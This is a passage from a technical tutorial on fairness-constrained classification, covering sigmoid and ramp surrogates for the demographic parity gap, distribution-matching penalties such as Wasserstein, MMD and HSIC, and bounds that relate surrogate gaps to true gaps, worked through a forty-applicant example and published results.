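$$\tilde p_A(s) = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i\in A} K_w(s-f_i), \qquad K_w(u) = w\,\sigma(wu)\bigl(1-\sigma(wu)\bigr).$$

The surrogate selection rate is the area under $\tilde p_A$ to the right of 0. The width of each hill is proportional to $1/w$, and 95% of its area lies within $3.66/w$ of its centre. The other surrogates use different shapes. The ramp uses a flat-topped block, Cho and colleagues' method uses a normal curve, and the tanh surrogate uses half a hill, so only people above the threshold contribute to its selection rate.

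When training raises the model's constant term, the surrogate selection rate of A rises at the rate $\tilde p_A(0)$, the height of the smoothed density at the threshold. This is an estimate of $p_A(0)$, the rate at which the selection rate rises in the whole population. The earlier densities of 0.13 and 0.28 for the forty applicants came from a flat window of 1.5 on either side of the threshold, which is the gradient of a ramp with a slope of one third. The sigmoid with slope 1 gives densities of 0.065 and 0.136.

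How much the smoothing distorts the gap depends on where the scores lie. The two large groups have normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 1 and selection rates of 0.40 and 0.15. With slope 1, their surrogate selection rates are about 0.45 and 0.30, so the surrogate gap is 0.15, which is smaller than the true gap of 0.25 but has the right sign. With slope 5, the surrogate gap is about 0.24. The forty applicants are a harder case because the noise often changes the decision for rejected people in group B but almost never for those in group A.

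### The price of a steep slope

The derivative of the sigmoid surrogate with respect to a person's score is $w\,\sigma(wz)(1-\sigma(wz))$. At the threshold this is $w/4$, so increasing the slope from 1 to 5 raises it from 0.25 to 1.25. At a score of ln 4, the same change lowers it from 0.16 to 0.005, and a slope of 16 lowers it to about 0.000000004. For a person at distance $d$ from the threshold, the derivative is largest when the slope is about $1.54/d$, which is 1.1 for someone at ln 4. At steeper slopes, it falls roughly exponentially.

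The gradient of a steep surrogate therefore depends mainly on fewer people. Suppose a random batch contains 85 members of a group like the large group B above, whose selection rate is 0.15. Practically all of them are within $3.66/w$ of the threshold at slope 1, but only about 29 are at slope 5 and about nine at slope 16. With so few people, the gradient varies from one batch to the next.

Suppose the engineer adds λ times the signed surrogate gap to the loss for the forty applicants and uses a learning rate of 1. In the first step, the penalty raises the constant by 0.07λ at slope 1 and by 0.002λ at slope 5. The slope-5 surrogate matches the gap almost perfectly, but it moves the model about thirty times more slowly. Yao and colleagues say they don't make $w$ as large as possible because the gradient weakens in this way.

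The sigmoid is not convex at any slope, because it curves upward below the threshold and downward above it. With a large enough sigmoid penalty, even logistic regression can have several local minima, so the result of training may depend on the starting point. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained deep networks on photographs and Yelp reviews and found that the sigmoid reduced accuracy slightly more than their log-sigmoid surrogates did. They suspect that the additional local optima are the reason, and warn that the sigmoid's flat ends may also cause vanishing gradients in deep networks.

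A steep slope does not remove the error either, because the error moves to the people near the threshold. Suppose training with slope 5 raises the constant by 1.21. The 17 rejected people in B then have scores of −0.175, and each counts as 0.294 of a selected person. Together they add five to the three selected people, so B's total is eight, the same as A's. The surrogate gap is zero, but all 17 people are still below the threshold and the true gap is still 0.25. The same thing can happen at a steeper slope $w$ if the rejected people are $0.875/w$ below the threshold.

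### Choosing the slope

Yao and colleagues try slopes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and keep the one with the best fairness on a validation set. Padh and colleagues use $c = 3$ because it worked well in their experiments. They say that a higher value approximates the true gap better but makes the gradient behave worse.

The table shows the search results Yao and colleagues got with linear classifiers. The figures are average absolute demographic parity gaps on test data, with standard deviations.

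| Dataset | No constraint | Linear surrogate | Sigmoid, slope 1 | Sigmoid, chosen slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.182 ± 0.018 | 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.033 ± 0.011 | 0.029 ± 0.010 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.192 ± 0.003 | 0.037 ± 0.041 | 0.021 ± 0.044 | 0.014 ± 0.031 |
| COMPAS | 0.281 ± 0.035 | 0.039 ± 0.022 | 0.034 ± 0.013 | 0.030 ± 0.018 |

Most of the improvement over the linear surrogate came from bounding the surrogate rather than from tuning its slope. The chosen slope did better than slope 1 on every dataset, but by less than one standard deviation, and accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The search for a slope was also noisy because the validation set was 5% of the data. For COMPAS that is about 264 people, so the standard error of a measured gap could be as high as 0.06, which is far too large to detect a difference of 0.004 between two slopes.

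All these authors keep the slope fixed during training. An engineer can instead anneal it, starting with a gentle slope so that nearly everyone influences training, then raising it in stages until the surrogate is close to the step function. In the early stages, however, the surrogate may have the wrong sign. For the forty applicants, the equal opportunity surrogate has the wrong sign until the slope passes about 2.2, so a penalty on its absolute value would at first widen the true gap. An engineer who anneals the slope should therefore track the true gap at every stage.

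### The scale of the scores

The effect of the slope $w$ depends on the scale of the scores, because $\sigma(w \times 2z) = \sigma(2w \times z)$. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant changes no decisions, so the true gap doesn't change, but it has the same effect on the surrogate gap as multiplying the slope by that constant.

Training can lower the penalised objective by shrinking the scores, without changing any decision. Suppose an engineer uses slope 5 on the forty applicants, and the model divides every score by five. The surrogate gap falls from 0.249 to about 0, since slope 5 on the smaller scores is the same as slope 1 on the old ones. The prediction loss also falls, from 0.524 to 0.512, because the two qualified people with a score of −7 now have a score of −1.4 and add much less to it.

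In other models, shrinking the scores raises the loss because it makes correct predictions less confident. A model that fits its training data well tends to have large scores, which steepen the surrogate without any change in $w$. Heavy regularisation flattens it by keeping the weights and scores small. A slope that works for one dataset or model may therefore be too gentle or too steep for another.

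Authors also measure the distance to the threshold in different units. Yao and colleagues multiply the score, while Khatti and colleagues multiply the predicted probability minus the threshold by 50. Near a probability of one half, the probability changes about a quarter as fast as the score, so Khatti and colleagues' factor of 50 is equivalent to a factor of about 12.5 on the score.

The choice of units explains a result in Khatti and colleagues' experiments. They required the ratio of the two groups' surrogate selection rates to be at least some chosen value, then measured the ratio of the true rates. Without the factor of 50, the true ratio came close to the chosen value using the smoothed step but fell far short using the sigmoid. With the factor, the true ratio closely matched the chosen value for both surrogates.

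With a threshold of one half, the probability minus the threshold lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and over that range the sigmoid runs from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of two surrogate selection rates can therefore never fall below 0.61, so every model meets any required ratio up to 0.61, even a model that selects nobody from one group. The unscaled ramp turns the probability minus one half back into the probability, so the smoothed step was close to the average predicted probability. It did well on their data but would not have done so on the forty applicants, because the two groups there have equal average probabilities.

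Khatti and colleagues report that the steeper curves did not make their training problem harder to solve. One likely reason is that they calculated each update from the whole training set, which for Adult is 26,048 people, so there were probably enough people near the threshold even for a narrow kernel. They obtained similar results with smaller random batches that contained equal numbers from the two groups. However, a training run on Adult took 380 minutes with the smoothed step and 217 minutes with the sigmoid.

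## Penalties that match whole score distributions

Sigmoid-type surrogates approximate the decision at one threshold. Another kind of surrogate penalizes differences between the two groups' whole score distributions. If the distributions match, the same share of A and B scores above any threshold, so the demographic parity gap is zero wherever the employer puts the cutoff. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call this condition strong demographic parity. Most work on these penalties compares predicted probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and selects people above one half.

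The plain sigmoid surrogate aims only for equal average probabilities, which is a much weaker requirement. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on Adult with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average probabilities. That difference fell from 25.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but the true gap fell only from 21.8 to 15.6.

### The gap averaged over every threshold

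The average of a set of probabilities equals the share of people above a threshold $t$, averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1. The difference between two groups' averages is therefore the signed gap averaged over all thresholds:

$$\text{mean}_A - \text{mean}_B = \int_0^1 \bigl[P(p>t\mid A)-P(p>t\mid B)\bigr]\,dt.$$

Gaps of opposite sign cancel in this integral. Taking the absolute value at each threshold prevents that:

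$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \bigl|P(p>t\mid A)-P(p>t\mid B)\bigr|\,dt.$$

This is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is usually defined as the smallest average distance that one group's probabilities would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree.

The forty applicants show both. On the probability scale, their gaps at different thresholds are as follows.

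| Threshold on the probability | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 0.999 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The signed average is about 0, because −0.12 and −0.03 cancel 0.15. The absolute average is 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.03, or 0.30. Moving probabilities gives the same figure if we sort each group from lowest to highest and pair people by rank. Twelve pairs are about 0.2 apart (0.001 in A, 0.2 in B), five are 0.6 apart (0.8 and 0.2) and three are about 0.2 apart (0.8 and 0.999). The average distance is about 6/20, or 0.30.

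Han and colleagues propose this quantity as a fairness metric called ABCC, the area between the groups' cumulative curves. Their second metric, ABPC, is the area between the density curves. It ranges from 0 to 2 and requires estimating each density. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, prefer the largest gap at any threshold, which is 0.60 for the forty applicants. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists beside the Wasserstein distance as a measure of strong demographic parity.

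### Computing a penalty from a batch

To compute the Wasserstein distance, the computer sorts each group's probabilities and pairs them by rank. If the groups are the same size, the gradient moves each person's probability towards their partner's. If the sizes differ, one person may have several partners, each with a fractional weight. Sorting is fast, and a gradient step took Jiang and colleagues about 0.02 seconds. They measure each group's distance from the barycentre, a compromise distribution chosen so that matching it changes as few decisions as possible on average over all thresholds.

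The first training steps can move scores in the wrong direction for the threshold in use. Of the 17 rejected people in B, twelve have partners at 0.001 and five have partners at 0.8. A model that can tell the 17 apart lowers the scores of the twelve and raises those of the five, which closes the gap. If all 17 have the same features, their scores must move together. Lowering them by 0.01 reduces the distance by 0.0035, so the penalty moves B's rejected applicants away from selection.

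Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces sorting with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two probabilities are. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, use it in a framework called MinDiff. Their Gaussian kernel is $k(p,q)=e^{-(p-q)^2/\ell^2}$, which is 1 for identical probabilities and close to 0 for pairs much further apart than the kernel length $\ell$. If $\bar k_{AA}$, $\bar k_{BB}$ and $\bar k_{AB}$ are the average similarities within A, within B and between the groups, the squared discrepancy is

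$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k_{AA}+\bar k_{BB}-2\,\bar k_{AB}.$$

The penalty is zero when people's scores are, on average, as similar to the other group's scores as to their own group's. The kernel length has the same role as the slope in a sigmoid. For the forty applicants, the penalty is 0.185 with a length of 0.5 but 0.00002 with a length of 5, because a kernel that wide responds almost only to the difference in average scores, which is zero here. If the kernel is very narrow, $\bar k_{AB}$ is almost zero and stays there when the groups move slightly closer, so the gradient disappears. On Adult, Prost and colleagues got the best results with lengths between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's probabilities.

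The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether people with similar probabilities tend to belong to the same group:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

Entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two people's probabilities, $L_{ij}$ is 1 if they share a group and 0 otherwise, $H$ subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace adds up the products of corresponding entries. With two groups, the formula reduces to

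$$\text{HSIC} = 2\left(\frac{N_AN_B}{N^2}\right)^2\text{MMD}^2,$$

so the two penalties differ only in scale. The scale matters when an engineer reuses a penalty weight. At the group sizes in Adult and Bank Marketing, the same discrepancy gives an HSIC about 23 times as large on Adult.

With HSIC, a single formula covers any number of groups. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) apply it one step earlier, to the embedding, the list of numbers from which a network calculates its outputs. Their method splits the embedding into a part that the classifier uses, where training lowers the HSIC, and a part that it ignores, where training raises it. They prove that a low HSIC limits the gap between the groups' average outputs, but the proof does not cover thresholded decisions.

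Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use the same three averages but take logarithms:

$$D_{CS} = \ln \bar k_{AA} + \ln \bar k_{BB} - 2\ln \bar k_{AB}.$$

This estimates a quantity that is zero only when the two groups' densities are proportional, and therefore identical, since every density has a total area of 1. The logarithm helps when the groups are far apart, because ln $\bar k_{AB}$ still changes steeply where $\bar k_{AB}$ itself is nearly flat.

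Liu and colleagues say that their penalty gives a tighter bound than both MMD and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how two distributions differ. They prove only that it is never larger than the KL divergence when both distributions are normal. For MMD, they argue geometrically that their penalty measures the angle between the groups' average positions in a space defined by the kernel, and so ignores differences of scale, while MMD measures the distance between those positions. The proof also doesn't cover the fairness gaps, and a smaller penalty does not by itself give a tighter limit on a gap.

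The table gives each measure for the forty applicants, with a kernel length of 0.5. In the last column, every applicant the classifier rejects has a probability of 0.45 and every applicant it selects has 0.55, so no decision changes.

| Measure | All forty | Qualified people only | All forty, squeezed to 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Difference in average probability | 0.001 | −0.16 | 0.025 |
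| Wasserstein-1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| Squared MMD | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.005 |
| HSIC | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| Largest gap at any threshold | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The three kernel measures use the similarity of every pair of people in a batch, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 256 has 65,536 entries in its similarity matrix, which is little work for modern hardware.

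### An adversary that guesses the group

The adversarial method needs no formula for the distance. A second model, the adversary, receives the classifier's score and predicts the person's group. Training alternates between the two models. The adversary takes a step to lower its own loss, and the classifier then takes a step to lower

$$\text{prediction loss} - \lambda \times \text{adversary's loss}.$$

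If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, no adversary can use them to predict group membership better than by guessing from the group sizes. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) shows that, under certain conditions, a classifier that converges in adversarial training satisfies the chosen fairness standard. The method works with any classifier trained by gradient descent.

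An ideal adversary also measures the distance between the groups' score distributions. With two groups of equal size, its lowest possible cross-entropy is ln 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and that divergence is zero only when the distributions match. Among the forty applicants, each of the four scores occurs in only one group, so an ideal adversary identifies every applicant's group. It would still do so after a small change in the scores, so it provides no gradient. Jiang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly because it remains informative when the groups have no scores in common.

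Real adversaries are smoother and less capable than the ideal one, which restores a gradient but also brings back some earlier errors. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* suggests that a simple adversary is sometimes enough for a complex classifier. However, a logistic regression given only the forty probabilities detects no difference between the groups, because their averages are equal. If it is given the raw scores, as the adversary is in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018), it associates low scores with group A, whose mean score is lower. Training can then make the adversary less accurate by raising A's scores relative to B's, even though the classifier already selects more people from A.

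Adversarial training can also produce a useless classifier. In Han and colleagues' experiment on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, an adversary reduced the true gap to 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%, about the accuracy of a model that rejects everyone.

### Matching qualified people only

Each of these penalties has an equal opportunity version, which applies the same calculation only to people with true label 1. The adversary is then trained only on those examples, as *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) describes. For equalized odds, the adversary is trained on everyone and receives each person's score and true label.

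Some methods condition on label 0 because being selected is the bad outcome in their application. Prost and colleagues study systems that flag abusive comments, so they match the probabilities of non-abusive comments. *findr* (2026), a credit scoring method that uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, matches the scores of borrowers who did not default.

Matching the score distributions of two groups does not necessarily match the distributions among their qualified members. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues on the Adult dataset, an HSIC penalty on all scores reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women from 16.5 to 2.7 percentage points but increased the equal opportunity gap from 8.4 to 18.5.

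Matching whole distributions can also work better than matching simpler statistics when the penalty applies only to examples with the same label. Prost and colleagues compared MMD with a penalty on the correlation between group and predicted probability, applying both to the low-income people in the Adult dataset. MMD reduced the gap in false positive rates to below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83%, whereas the correlation penalty never reduced it below 0.02. In a production classifier at Google, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.2 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.8 times with MMD.

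The drawback is that each calculation includes few people. A random batch of 256 from the Adult training data contains about nine women and 53 men with high incomes. The usual MMD formula also compares each person with themselves, which adds a positive amount even when the two distributions are identical. With groups of nine and 53, this amount can reach 0.13, and it shrinks as probabilities within a group become more alike. Training with small batches therefore pushes the model toward similar predictions for everyone.

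### One threshold or all of them

Han and colleagues argue for matching distributions because thresholds change. A college admits a different number of students each year, and a doctor may lower the threshold for a diagnosis when a disease runs in the family. *AdapFair* (2024) adds that a threshold that gives equal rates on one dataset may not on another.

Correcting the gap at one threshold can even widen it at others. On Bank Marketing, Jiang and colleagues shifted the probabilities of five age groups to equalise their selection rates at a threshold of one half. By their measure, the gap at that threshold fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the average gap over all thresholds, summed over pairs of groups, rose from 0.61 to 1.06.

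An employer who makes one yes-or-no decision at a fixed threshold gains nothing from equality at other thresholds and may lose accuracy by enforcing it. Selecting five more people in B would close the gap among the forty applicants. Matching the distributions would also change the probabilities of people whose decisions stay the same. As with equal averages, matched probabilities are miscalibrated for at least one group when base rates differ. This matters to a lender who uses the probabilities to set interest rates.

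A heavy penalty can remove score differences between groups by removing most of the score differences between individuals. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment on predicting which communities have high crime rates, the Wasserstein penalty reduced the demographic parity gap at a threshold of 0.5 to 0, with an error rate of 0.313. The task defines about 30% of the communities as high-crime, so a model that labeled none of them high-crime would have had about the same error rate.

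An approximate match can still leave a large gap at the employer's threshold. The squeezed applicants have a Wasserstein distance of only 0.025 because their gap of 0.25 exists only at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55, but the employer's threshold is in that range. Training can move towards such a result by shrinking the scores, as it can with a sigmoid surrogate. Dividing all forty original scores by five lowers the distance from 0.30 to 0.21. *findr* acknowledges that its penalty does not guarantee any particular gap at a later threshold, and claims only that it reduces the need to correct thresholds after training.

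On the Adult dataset, Jin and colleagues found that a network trained with a penalty on the average gap had an average gap of 7.8 percentage points but a gap of 21.2 points at its worst threshold. Their alternative finds the threshold with the largest sigmoid-smoothed gap in each batch and reduces the gap there. It lowered the worst gap to 11.5 points and the average to 6.1. Sigmoid slopes of 10 and 20, applied to probabilities, worked better than 5 or 50. Unlike the average, the worst gap is an upper limit on the gap at whatever threshold the employer uses.

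## How far the true gap can be from the surrogate gap

Training lowers the surrogate gap, but the engineer wants a small true gap. The surrogate error is the true gap minus the surrogate gap. Substituting the two definitions gives

$$\hat\Delta_{DP}-\Delta_g=\frac1{N_A}\sum_{i\in A}\bigl(\mathbb 1(f_i>0)-g(f_i)\bigr)-\frac1{N_B}\sum_{i\in B}\bigl(\mathbb 1(f_i>0)-g(f_i)\bigr),$$

where $f_i$ is person $i$'s score and $\mathbb 1(f_i>0)$ is the step function. Yao and colleagues, who call the difference the surrogate-fairness gap, start their analysis from this identity. A selected person contributes the amount by which the surrogate value falls short of 1, and a rejected person contributes minus the surrogate value.

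A crude surrogate still gives the correct gap if its average error is the same in both groups. Among the forty applicants, the sigmoid with slope 1 counts each selected person in A as 0.8 and each rejected person in B as 0.2. The average error is 0.08 in A and −0.17 in B. The surrogate error is the difference between them, 0.25, which is as large as the true gap.

### A bound on the true gap

The surrogate error is small if the surrogate is close to 1 for everyone the classifier selects and close to 0 for everyone it rejects. Suppose the values are between $1-\gamma$ and 1 for selected people and between 0 and $\gamma$ for rejected people, with $\gamma$ below one half. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the selection rates and $s_A$ and $s_B$ the surrogate selection rates. Group A's surrogate rate is lowest when its selected people count as $1-\gamma$ and its rejected people as 0. It is highest when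 they count as 1 and $\gamma$. Therefore

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_A \;\le\; s_A \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,r_A+\gamma,$$

and the same holds for B. Subtracting B's upper limit from A's lower limit gives

$$s_A-s_B \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)(r_A-r_B)-\gamma.$$

Solving for $r_A-r_B$ limits the true gap from above, and exchanging the groups limits it from below. If the surrogate gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, then

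$$|\hat\Delta_{DP}|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The true gap for the forty applicants is within 0.001 of this bound. With slope 1, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the surrogate gap is 0.0007, so the bound is 0.251, while the true gap is 0.25. If the scores of 7 and −7 were infinite, the bound would equal the true gap, so no smaller bound can hold in general. The worst case occurs when the surrogate undercounts every selected person in one group and overcounts every rejected person in the other.

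The same argument applies to equal opportunity if the rates include only qualified people. The surrogate gap is then −0.159, and the signed version of the bound shows that the true gap, which is 0.05, is at most 0.051.

Guaranteeing a true gap of at most 0.05 requires $\gamma$ to be below 0.048, even if the surrogate gap is zero. With $\gamma$ at 0.02, the surrogate gap must be at most 0.029. For a sigmoid with slope 5, a $\gamma$ of 0.02 means nobody has a score within 0.78 of the threshold.

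As with the error term of Donini and colleagues, an engineer can check this condition only after training, when it is just as easy to compute the true gap by counting decisions. The bound is more useful for explaining which scores make the two gaps differ than for certifying a trained model.

### The published constants

Two papers state smaller bounds. Yao and colleagues give $\varepsilon/2+\gamma$ in the version current in April 2024, and Khatti and colleagues give $\varepsilon+\gamma$ in the version current in October 2025. The forty applicants meet the conditions of both theorems, but their true gap exceeds both bounds at every slope in the table.

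| Sigmoid slope | $\gamma$ | Surrogate gap | True gap | $(\varepsilon+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ | $\varepsilon+\gamma$ | $\varepsilon/2+\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.176 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.2498 | 0.125 |

The proof by Yao and colleagues assumes a surrogate that is 0 at the threshold and takes opposite values at opposite scores. The hyperbolic tangent meets these conditions, but the sigmoid doesn't, because it is one half at the threshold and $\sigma(-z)$ equals $1-\sigma(z)$. The formula also fails as the slope grows. In that limit, $\gamma$ goes to zero and the surrogate gap becomes the true gap, so the formula would require the true gap to be at most half of itself, which is impossible unless the true gap is zero.

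Khatti and colleagues avoid that problem by working with $2g-1$, which takes opposite values at opposite scores. But doubling the surrogate also doubles its distance from the ideal value. If $g$ is at least $1-\gamma$, then $2g-1$ is at least $1-2\gamma$, but their proof uses $1-\gamma$. With the correct range, their argument gives $\varepsilon+2\gamma$. That limit is valid, but it is never tighter than $(\varepsilon+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ unless it exceeds 1, which no gap can do anyway.

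The error by Khatti and colleagues makes little difference when the surrogate is steep. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 and $\gamma$ at 0.01, their limit is 0.060 and the correct one is 0.061. The formula of Yao and colleagues gives 0.035, so an engineer using it would wrongly conclude that a tolerance of 0.05 is safe.

### People close to the threshold

Real scores include some close to the threshold, so the condition rarely holds for everybody. Yao and colleagues therefore let $k$ people violate it and add a term to their bound:

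$$\frac12\left(\frac1{N_A}+\frac1{N_B}\right)k.$$

The derivation above extends in the same way. A sigmoid is at least one half for selected people and at most one half for rejected people, so each exception adds at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ to the error in the group's total. If $k_A$ people in A and $k_B$ in B are exceptions,

$$|\hat\Delta_{DP}|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma+(\tfrac12-\gamma)\left(\frac{k_A}{N_A}+\frac{k_B}{N_B}\right)}{1-\gamma}.$$

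If 1% of the men and 1% of the women in the Adult training data are exceptions, the bound rises by about 0.01. Yao and colleagues' term adds 0.023, because it allows for all 260 exceptions being in the same group.

Yao and colleagues conclude that equal group sizes give a tighter bound, and tested this by copying members of the smaller group or dropping members of the larger one. Both changes produced smaller gaps on test data that kept the original proportions, though accuracy sometimes fell. The bound does not explain the improvement, because it depends on the share of exceptions in each group, which copying leaves roughly unchanged by raising $k_B$ and $N_B$ together. A likelier cause is that the smaller group then counts for more in the prediction loss.

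When scores are smoothly spread, the error is usually far below the worst case. For example, if the two large groups have normally distributed scores with selection rates of 0.40 and 0.15, a sigmoid with slope 5 gives a surrogate gap of 0.24. The true gap is 0.25, so the error is about 0.01. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, 63% of A and 43% of B are exceptions, and the bound on the error is 0.78.

The errors are small because they cancel. The sigmoid undercounts people just above the threshold and overcounts people just below it, and a smooth density has almost as many of one as of the other. What remains depends on how fast each density changes at the threshold:

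$$\hat\Delta_{DP}-\Delta_g\;\approx\;\frac{\pi^2}{6w^2}\bigl(p_A'(0)-p_B'(0)\bigr).$$

For the two normal groups and slope 5, this gives an error of 0.009. Doubling the slope divides the error by four. The approximation fails when training pushes many people to one side of the threshold, as in the earlier example where 17 rejected applicants had scores of −0.175.

### Setting a limit and measuring what results

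In the scaling experiment described earlier, Khatti and colleagues required the ratio of the two groups' surrogate selection rates to be at least a chosen value $\delta$. With the sigmoid, the true ratio came close to $\delta$ only after they multiplied the distance to the threshold by 50.

The constraint affected training only when it required a ratio above about 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult and 0.7 to 0.8 on Law School, close to the ratios in the labels (0.36 and 0.78). Results for lower required ratios therefore do not test the surrogate.

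The limits on $s_A$ and $s_B$ explain why scaling helps and where it might not be enough. If the surrogate ratio is at least $\delta$, then

$$\frac{r_B}{r_A}\;\ge\;\delta-\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,r_A}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.01, requiring a surrogate ratio of 0.8 guarantees a true ratio of 0.76 if the selection rate in A is 0.25, but only 0.60 if it is 0.05. A ratio limit therefore needs a steeper surrogate when the classifier selects few people. With a factor of 50 on the probability, a $\gamma$ of 0.01 means nobody has a probability between 0.41 and 0.59.

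At a required ratio of 0.8, the violations calculated from the surrogate and from the decisions agreed to within 0.001 on both Adult and Law School. Accuracy was 81.4% on Adult and 90.1% on Law School, where predicting that everyone passes is right 89.1% of the time. Agreement was worse for another limit, which Khatti and colleagues call equal impact. On Law School, the surrogate was exactly at this limit, while the decisions were inside it by 0.17. The error was on the safe side, but a surrogate that closely matches the decisions for one constraint may not do so for another.

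These results come from the training data. Khatti and colleagues report similar figures on test data.

### Consistency as the data grow

A bound for one dataset doesn't show whether more data would eventually remove the surrogate error. Kim, Ohn and colleagues (*SLIDE*, 2022) call a training method fairness-consistent if the probability that the trained model's population gap exceeds the tolerance by any fixed amount goes to zero as the training set grows.

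Minimising the hinge loss on enough data, under suitable conditions, gives a classifier whose error rate approaches the lowest possible. Kim and colleagues argue that no similar guarantee holds for a hinge constraint on the gap, because the hinge constraint and the true one allow different models no matter how much data there is.

Their evidence is a small example with two features. For each tolerance, they compared the linear models that satisfy the true constraint with those that satisfy the surrogate constraint, choosing the surrogate's limit to make the two sets as similar as possible. The distance between the sets grew with the tolerance for the hinge but stayed small for their own surrogate. The main version of the example uses a constraint on similar individuals, and they report the same pattern for demographic parity.

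The proof for the difference of hinge averages uses the forty applicants. Suppose the population consists of four types of people that a model can tell apart, matching the four rows of the original table in the same proportions. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores rise for the two types whose members are all qualified. For the other two types, the scores that minimize it are −1.61 in A and −2.77 in B, where $\max(0,1+z)$ is 0. If the model gives the all-qualified type a score of 10 in A and 28.3 in B, the hinge averages are both 4.4.

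The constraint then barely raises the loss, because both scores are so high that those people contribute almost no loss. Every decision stays the same and the true gap is still 0.25, whether the data contain forty people or forty million. The linear surrogate fails in the same way, with a score of about 36 for the top type in B.

### SLIDE

A surrogate that stops at 1 prevents this, since a score of 28 counts no more than a score of 1. The surrogate that Kim and colleagues propose, SLIDE, is a ramp that starts at the threshold:

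$$g_\tau(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0\\ z/\tau & 0<z\le\tau\\ 1 & z>\tau.\end{cases}$$

SLIDE's width $\tau$ shrinks as the dataset grows. SLIDE is never above the step function, and only selected people with scores between 0 and $\tau$ cause an error. For smooth densities, the surrogate error is about $\tau/2$ times the difference between the groups' densities at the threshold. For the two normal groups and $\tau = 0.1$, this gives an error of about 0.008.

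Kim and colleagues prove that the population gap exceeds the tolerance by at most a multiple of the sum of four terms: the slack the engineer allows in the constraint, a surrogate error term $M\tau$, a measure of the model's flexibility, and a sampling term $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. A wider ramp is easier to train with, and its width $\tau$ can be as large as the sampling term without slowing the convergence. For the 26,048 people in the Adult training data, the sampling term is 0.02.

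$M$ is the weak point because it depends on the trained model. It is moderate if scores are spread smoothly around the threshold and very large if training concentrates them there. On the population of four types, the lowest-loss way to satisfy a SLIDE constraint of zero is to give the top type in A a score of $0.375\tau$. Each person of that type then counts as 0.375 of a person, so A's surrogate rate matches B's rate of 0.15, but the classifier still selects them all. The true gap is 0.25 for every $\tau$, so SLIDE is not consistent on this population either.

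Kim and colleagues recommend estimating $M\tau$ from the data after training and discarding the model if the estimate exceeds a tenth of the measured gap. This check would catch the four-type example. No model failed it in their experiments.

The comparison tested surrogates on three datasets, with penalty weights chosen to give similar accuracy. Within each dataset, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The table shows average demographic parity gaps on test data over three random splits.

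| Dataset | Covariance | Linear | Hinge | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Law School | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

SLIDE has the smallest gap in every row, but two facts weaken the comparison. The covariance is a fixed multiple of the linear surrogate gap, so the first two columns should agree, yet they differ by 0.013 on Bank Marketing. The gaps are also close to sampling noise, since a model with no population gap would have an average absolute gap of about 0.007 on the roughly 9,000 people in the Adult test data. The table supports the claim that bounded surrogates do at least as well as unbounded ones, but it doesn't justify ranking methods whose gaps differ only slightly.

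### Fisher consistency

Another notion, Fisher consistency, concerns the objective that training minimises. A surrogate objective is Fisher consistent if its minimiser over the whole population, among all possible scoring functions, makes the same decisions as the minimiser of the true objective. Song, Yang and colleagues work out when this holds for penalised training in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026).

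In their main example, the true objective is half the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the covariance between group and decision. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a person with given features is qualified, $q$ the probability that the person belongs to A, and $\pi_A$ the share of A in the population. The best classifier selects the person if

$$\eta-\lambda\,(q-\pi_A)>\tfrac12,$$

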